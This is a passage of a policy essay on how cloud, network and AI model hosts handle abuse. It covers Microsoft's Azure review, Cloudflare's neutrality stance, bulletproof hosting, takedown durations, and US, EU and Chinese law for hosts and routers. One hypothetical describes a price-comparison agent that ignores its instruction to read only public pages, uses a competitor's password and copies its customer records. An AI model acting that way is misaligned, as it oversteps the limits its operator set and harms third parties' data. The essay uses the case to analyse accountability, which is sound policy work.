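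Microsoft had to investigate private files after The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, an elite cyber warfare group. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that Microsoft's terms prohibited this use.

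In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), says the review examined the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails, without opening the Israeli defence ministry's files. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

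Unlike the group Microsoft had sued over stolen AI access, this was a paying customer whose identity Microsoft knew, but Microsoft couldn't tell from that what the customer was storing. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see under its privacy commitments. Business records helped confirm the allegation after someone else had made it. The unit had seven weeks to move its data after the first report.

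### Whether infrastructure companies should judge conduct

In Cloudflare's August 2022 policy, *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak argue for neutrality. They compare protection from attacks to the service of a fire brigade, which shouldn't refuse to save the homes of people with bad morals. Withdrawing protection doesn't remove a website's content, but it lets other people illegally knock the site offline.

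Prince and Starzak also write that after Cloudflare dropped two extremist sites, the Daily Stormer in 2017 and 8chan in 2019, authoritarian governments made many more demands for it to drop human rights groups, often quoting Cloudflare's explanations. They don't say how many demands it received, but more than 20% of the web relies on Cloudflare, so giving in to even a few could do a lot of harm. They argue that legislatures and courts should decide what stays online.

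Cloudflare does judge material that it hosts itself, and bans malware, for example. It tries to apply these rules narrowly. If one shop on a platform with millions of shops breaks them, Cloudflare won't automatically cut off the platform. Prince and Starzak reason that the organisations closest to the content can judge it best.

Critics reply that a company that declines to judge still helps the people it serves. Spamhaus' *Too big to care?* (2024) says that criminals have used Cloudflare's services for years to hide their activities. Han and colleagues found that Cloudflare served 34% of 440 misinformation websites but 18% of ordinary ones. Cloudflare's tolerance may explain part of the difference, but misinformation websites also attract attacks, and Cloudflare offers free protection against them.

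Neutrality is also hard to maintain. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* reports that Cloudflare also called its two earlier withdrawals of service dangerous. A company that makes an exception when a case is bad enough is already judging its customers, and they can't predict when it will make the next exception. Clear rules published in advance would be fairer.

Such rules should be easier to write for agents than for websites, because they can mostly cover actions, such as break-ins, rather than opinions. A host may still need to take a political position when a government uses an agent for surveillance. Microsoft's approach seems reasonable in those cases, because the company applied an existing rule, brought in outside lawyers and explained its reasons publicly.

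### Hosts that tolerate abuse

Some hosting companies deliberately ignore complaints and sell this as a service, known as bulletproof hosting. In 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down one of the largest, MaxiDed, and seized seven years of records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used these records in *Platforms in Everything* to work out how the business operated.

MaxiDed had no network of its own. Independent merchants rented servers from ordinary hosts, and MaxiDed resold them with a list of the kinds of abuse allowed on each server. After complaints led to the suspension of one server, MaxiDed told the customer to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get it back. The arrangement resembles the Chinese transfer stations that sell access to Claude through other people's accounts.

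The servers came from 394 ordinary hosts. Fifteen of them supplied half of the servers that MaxiDed sold for abuse, but if those fifteen had come under pressure, the merchants could have moved to the others. MaxiDed also had plenty of spare supply, since customers bought only a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer. Two merchants offered 89% of those packages, but outsiders would have had trouble finding them. When the researchers checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts, public address records showed no sign of resale in 76% of cases.

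MaxiDed was more vulnerable financially. It took in $3.4 million over the seven years but made less than $280,000 in profit, about 8% of revenue. Noroozian and colleagues think even a small increase in its costs might have made the business unsustainable. If transfer stations have similar margins, closing their accounts could be more effective than their quick return suggests.

A large number of complaints doesn't prove that a host tolerates abuse. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) cites a finding by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues that characteristics such as size, price and business model explain more than 84% of the variation in abuse between hosts. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) recommends that independent researchers monitor hosts' abuse rates and that hosts keep them below a set limit. Anyone doing this for model hosts should compare companies with similar prices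 and customers. Otherwise the limit might penalise a host for being cheap, or allow an expensive one to do very little about abuse.

### How long takedowns last

| Action | What fell | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Network companies disconnect McColo, November 2008 | Spam, by about 60% | About four months |
| Police seize 48 attack services, December 2022 | Denial-of-service attacks, by 20% to 40% | At most about six weeks |
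| Police seize 11 attack services, May 2023 | Very little | Not applicable |
| Companies drop Kiwi Farms, September and October 2022 | Posts, users and traffic, by about half | Still lower at the end of 2022 |

McColo was an American host whose servers controlled botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to these botnets. The two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after a newspaper showed them evidence of what its customers were doing. Spamhaus, which tracks spam, saw spam drop by about 60%. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because people measured at different points in the delivery of email.

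McColo then got back online through another network company, Telia. Telia disconnected it within hours, but the botnets had already started sending spam again. Spam began to recover after two weeks, even with McColo offline.

Customers of denial-of-service sellers also found alternatives quickly. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after police seized these sellers' web addresses. Of the 48 services seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized the following May returned. The revived sites got 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks recovered, so many customers had probably gone elsewhere. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them.

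Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach from December 2017 to June 2018, when it bought search advertisements warning people that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and appears to have stopped attacks on British targets from growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

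The action against Kiwi Farms may have lasted longer because a forum's members need to gather in one place. Someone buying an attack can use any working seller, and an agent's operator can switch hosts just as easily. A campaign against a few lax hosts would probably have to continue for months to have much effect.

### What carries over to model hosts

Contract terms are the easiest of these measures for model hosts to adopt. The Parler ruling suggests that American courts may let a host hold a router or reseller responsible for its customers' conduct and suspend it immediately, but the ruling was preliminary and Parler hadn't denied breaching its contract. An operator who blames a stolen key or a faulty agent would have a better case than Parler did.

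Complaint desks will need to change more, because a victim can't use WHOIS to find out which company runs an agent's model. A shared desk could send each complaint, along with any text to search for, to all the large model hosts. Companies would also need a deadline for forwarding complaints. If a host, a router and a reseller each took a day, it would take three days to trace a complaint to a customer.

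A host that ignores complaints may still depend on a cloud company for its chips. That company could threaten to withdraw them, which would fit the enforcer role proposed for compute providers. Replacing the chips needed for a very large model would probably be harder than replacing MaxiDed's cheap servers. But the threat would work only if other cloud companies refused to supply the host. As with resellers, the cloud company should usually give the host a deadline first, so that the host's honest customers can move.

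Model hosts have a weaker claim to neutrality than Cloudflare because their machines generate the commands an agent runs, while Cloudflare mostly passes on pages that other people wrote. If the organisation closest to the content can judge it best, as Prince and Starzak argue, that will often be the model host. A model host can also check text as it passes through, which Microsoft couldn't do with stored files without breaking its promises to customers. Routing services are closer to Cloudflare's position and have more reason to leave these judgements to the host.

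Model hosts also have to act faster. A phishing page keeps catching people until someone removes it, so removing it a day after a complaint still protects later victims. An agent can copy a database in minutes, and a complaint the next day won't get the data back. Complaints are therefore mainly useful to model hosts for finding what their monitoring software missed.

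## Choosing which duties to make law

Most of what model hosts and routing services do about harmful agents is voluntary. US law mainly controls chips, and EU law mainly regulates the companies that develop models. China comes closest to requiring hosts to identify their customers and act on abuse, but only for services offered to the public there.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The US government has been trying since 2021 to make cloud companies check their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies collect every customer's name, address, payment source, email address, phone number and network addresses. The companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owned a quarter of a corporate customer, and keep the records for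 two years after the account closed or was last used. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and drop foreign resellers that didn't check their own customers.

The proposal seems never to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and part of its legal basis has since been revoked. The checks on foreign customers rest on a 2021 executive order that was still in effect in March, when the Federal Register (2026) published a notice continuing the related national emergency. The reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers rest on a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department could still finish the rules on customer checks, but would probably need new authority for the rest.

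Even a finished rule would probably not cover model hosts. It applies to services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", whereas a host's customers send prompts to a model the host has already set up. The rule would reach someone who rented a server to run an open-weight model or the agent program itself. Routing services are less clear, because the Bureau counts proxy services, which also pass traffic on, as covered.

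The US has gone further in controlling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that sell a significant amount of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

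Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. Renting these chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $20 million a year, and together they could run 42 copies of Kimi K3, the largest of the open-weight models discussed earlier. The rule covers running models as well as training them, but a single harmful agent would need far less computing power than the threshold.

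The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) uses chip sales to impose identity checks more directly. It allows case-by-case approval of Nvidia H200 sales to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must describe how the buyer checks its own customers to keep out military and other banned users. They must also list any intended remote users in certain countries.

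Two bills would extend these powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and was still before a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Under the Bureau's existing guidance, from 2014, letting people use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export. The bill's wording might let the Bureau require licences for some uses of hosted models, although its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips.

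The other bill, which Josh Gottheimer introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would revive identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Cloud companies would have to tell the intelligence agencies about customers linked to certain foreign entities. The government would also have to report each year how many of those customers had malicious intent, which would help show whether the checks were worthwhile.

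The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against hosts for unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. A host that advertised zero data retention and kept customers' links anyway, as MiniMax did, could face a deception case. If a host ignored harmful agents but had never promised to look for them, the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair.

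The EU's AI Act applies to developers outside the EU if they offer models there. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses *systemic risk*, and its developer must assess the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold does not depend on how people use the finished model, as Ansari points out. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk systems, to which most of the obligations apply. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

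The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that store or pass on other people's content. A model hub fits this description, so it must handle reports of illegal uploads and explain its removals, but it doesn't have to test what models can do. Inference providers fit less well because they generate answers rather than store what customers upload. The Act limits the liability of services that merely transmit information, but a routing service that chooses where to send a request may not qualify.

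China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover public services, including those sold through an API. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a provider finds a user breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or suspend them, keep records and tell the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. The Cybersecurity Law requires network logs to be kept for at least six months. The trade in phone numbers and accounts behind the transfer stations suggests that many people get around the identity checks.

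| Law or proposal | Status | Chips | Training | Hosted inference | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud identity checks, 2024 | Proposed | Rented ones | Yes, but that part has lost its legal basis | Probably not | Only if the operator rents a server |
| US chip rules, January and November 2026 | In force | Yes | Yes | Only large amounts of computing, or particular buyers and users | No |
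| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Not specifically |
| Gottheimer's bill | Introduced | Rented ones | Yes | Probably not | Only if the operator rents a server |
| FTC's powers | In force | No | Rarely | Yes, if a company acts unfairly or deceptively | The same |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | No | Yes | Mostly through the developer | Yes, but few duties unless high-risk |
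| EU Digital Services Act | In force | No | No | Unclear; it does cover hubs | No |
| China's rules | In force | No | Yes, including training data | Yes, for public services | If offered to the public |

### One agent in four countries

Suppose a Dutch retailer uses an agent to compare prices. It sends requests through an American routing service to a Singaporean host running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The retailer tells the agent to read only public pages. The agent instead finds a Canadian competitor's password, logs in and copies its customer records.

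The retailer is a *deployer* under the AI Act, but it has few duties because comparing prices isn't a high-risk use. EU privacy law restricts what it can do with the copied records, and the Canadian company might sue it for damages. Neither would have required the retailer to supervise the agent closely.

The routing service must follow US sanctions law, its contract with the retailer and privacy rules on any personal data it handles. It doesn't have to verify who the retailer is, record which requests the retailer sent or answer the Canadian company's complaint. None of the AI Act's roles clearly describes a company that only passes requests on.

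The host owes the routing service whatever it promised in their contract. US rules may require the host to get a licence for its next shipment of chips and to ask questions about its Chinese customers, but they don't require it to check what a Dutch customer's agent is doing. The model's developer, Z.ai, may have to report serious incidents to the EU if GLM-5.2 counts as a systemic-risk model, but the host has no duty to tell Z.ai about this incident. If the model came from a hub, the hub did nothing wrong by listing it.

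The victim has the clearest duty to report. Canadian law requires it to tell its customers about a breach that could seriously harm them. To find out who was responsible, the victim might need an American court to order the router to identify the account and a Singaporean court to order the host to hand over the text, which the host may already have deleted.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of fragmentation the many-hands problem, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. Three modest duties would help. The router would have to attach a customer code to each request and record where it sent the request, the host would have to preserve matching text when it received a credible complaint, and both would have to respond within a few days.

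### Which duties, and for whom

Voluntary duties let companies change their methods quickly, and they can be designed by the companies that understand the models best. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models works this way. Developers can use it to comply with the AI Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that it requires much more on preventing misuse than the Act itself does. But a voluntary code doesn't bind the lax hosts that banned operators are likely to choose. Legislators could therefore make basic duties compulsory, such as passing on customer codes and answering complaints, and let companies decide how to detect abuse. In the US, leaving that decision to companies would also reduce the constitutional problem with compulsory scanning.

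Legislators also have to decide which services to cover. A threshold based on volume is easy to check from bills, but it would miss harmful agents that cost little to run. Training compute, another possible basis, is a poor measure of capability. Ansari suggests that a model could match one trained with 100 times as much computing by using more computing for each answer. Ansari also cites fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training as ways to stay under a training threshold.

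A threshold based on tested capability would cover the right models, but testing takes time and people will dispute the results. The threshold would also have to apply to every host of an equally capable open-weight model, or customers could avoid it by switching to a host it didn't cover. Because open-weight models catch up within months, a regulator would need to review its list of covered models at least twice a year. Volume could still determine which hosts have to file regular reports.

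Checking everyone's identity would remove the advantage of pretending to be a low-risk customer. The 2024 proposal requires companies to verify only foreign customers, so a foreign attacker could pose as an American. The Bureau asked whether the information collected would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones. But universal checks would extend the exclusion and privacy problems described earlier to every customer. At $1 each, checking OpenRouter's more than 10 million customers would cost at least $10 million, or about 7% of its annualised revenue in August. OpenRouter could afford that once, though it might lose more money from customers leaving.

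It therefore makes more sense to require full checks only for the riskiest capabilities. Companies already do this voluntarily, but a host that requires a passport loses customers to one that doesn't. A legal duty on every host of equally capable models would remove much of that disadvantage, at least in the countries that adopted it.

### Liability and protection

Making hosts liable for harm would give them a reason to look for abuse that no regulator had thought of. But heavy penalties for harm, with none for wrongful refusals, would encourage hosts to turn away legitimate business, as payment companies have done. Protecting companies from liability if they follow an approved standard reduces this pressure and makes clear to small hosts what they need to do.

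The 2024 proposal includes a version of this, under which cloud companies could avoid the identity checks by showing that they followed good security practices to deter abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, believing they would defeat the purpose. Their concern is reasonable if companies only have to submit a written policy, since written rules revealed so little about how shell-company providers behaved in practice. A regulator could instead make protection depend on how companies handle test customers and staged harmful sessions. Companies should lose it if they ignore abuse they know about, or repeatedly close innocent customers' accounts without a working appeal.

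Defining what a host "knows" will be difficult. The 2024 proposal counts deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. Under a similar rule for hosts, a prosecutor might argue that a company promised zero data retention to avoid learning about abuse. Lawmakers should specify that zero retention alone doesn't prove deliberate avoidance, provided the host scans requests as they pass through.

### Records, notice and supervision

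The 2024 proposal's two-year limit applies to identity records, not to customers' text, and any law for hosts should treat the two separately. Long after a request is sent, an investigator needs to be able to find out which account sent it. In a case as slow to surface as the Medicare breach, a host with a 30-day limit could have deleted the text before anyone looked for it. Keeping all text for 90 days would preserve it for longer, but would also roughly triple the amount a thief could steal at once. It seems better to require hosts to keep routing records for a year and text for 30 days, and to preserve particular sessions on request.

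Short deadlines for reporting incidents give victims time to change passwords and preserve evidence, while longer ones allow more accurate reports. Under the EU code, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. These rules mainly cover reports to governments, so a law for hosts should also require notice to victims. It could require a short warning within three days of finding credible evidence and a full report within a month.

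Writing the detailed rules under a law can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, but in August 2025 the government put off the final rule until May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). Legislators could put the main deadlines for hosts in the law itself, so they apply even if the detailed rules are late.

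It is also unclear who should supervise hosts. Export officials understand chips and foreign ownership, cybersecurity agencies understand attacks, and consumer regulators are more likely to hear from people who have wrongly lost their accounts. Responsibility in the US is already tangled. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

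In the EU, the AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder to tell which of them is responsible, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. A cybersecurity agency seems best placed to receive incident reports, because it can warn other victims. A separate body should handle customers' appeals, since an agency judged on the attacks it prevents has little reason to restore accounts. Countries could also recognise each other's inspections, so that a host in Singapore wouldn't need a separate inspection for every country it serves.

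### Objections to making these duties law

Regulation may entrench large companies. A compliance programme that costs $300,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue of a host earning $3 million but only 0.03% of the revenue of one earning $1 billion. Customers may also choose large suppliers because they seem legally safer. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, a study of the EU's data protection law by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found evidence of this. Just after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. The effect had faded overall by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most.

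The US cloud proposal would have let American resellers adopt their provider's identification programme. If small model hosts relied on a routing service's checks in the same way, they would depend more on OpenRouter, and perhaps soon on Stripe. A customer who has passed a check should therefore be able to use the result with any host, and the company that did the check should have to share it on equal terms. Small hosts could also have simpler reporting duties, but they should not be exempt from checks on the riskiest capabilities.

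Strict rules could also drive customers to hosts in other countries. Several companies and groups raised this concern about the US cloud proposal, and others expected experienced criminals to get around the checks. The concern about foreign hosts is strongest for ordinary open-weight models, which a foreign host can offer at a similar price, and weaker for closed models, whose developers can require every host to follow the same rules.

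Governments have some influence over foreign hosts too. The US could make chip licences depend on how a host handles abuse complaints, much as the H200 rule already covers a buyer's identity checks. This might work while hosts need American chips, but it would give one government a lot of power over what people elsewhere can do with AI. It would also give hosts another reason to buy Chinese chips. James Andrew Lewis, a technology policy expert quoted by Nover in *Banking rules are coming to AI*, made a similar prediction about China and the cloud proposal: "This buys us a few years, but it's not a permanent solution."

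The EU could instead regulate routing services that sell to European customers, and require them to send requests only to hosts that meet basic standards. In the example, this would have covered the Singaporean host without Singapore having to change its laws. European customers could still go directly to a foreign host, but they would lose the convenience of the router.

The most serious objection is that these duties give a few companies and governments power over what people can say and whether they can work. Losing access to models could close a business that runs on agents, especially if other hosts automatically copied the first host's ban.

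Limiting the duties to harmful actions, such as break-ins and fraud, would protect most speech. Customers also need a way to challenge decisions. The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend someone for illegal content or for breaking their terms, and larger online platforms must also offer an internal appeal. Legislators could extend both protections to customers of model hosts and routing services, and require appeals to be decided within a day or two when a suspension has stopped a business's agents.

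Governments should have to justify their decisions too. The 2024 proposal would require the Commerce Secretary to consider the effect on legitimate business and publish the grounds for the decision before restricting accounts from a particular country or foreign person. Gottheimer's bill would require the Secretary to ban certain foreign customers found to be using cloud services for malicious cyber activity, but it doesn't require published reasons or provide an appeal. A similar power over model hosts would need both published reasons and an appeal, because a customer wrongly cut off by government order couldn't move to another American provider.
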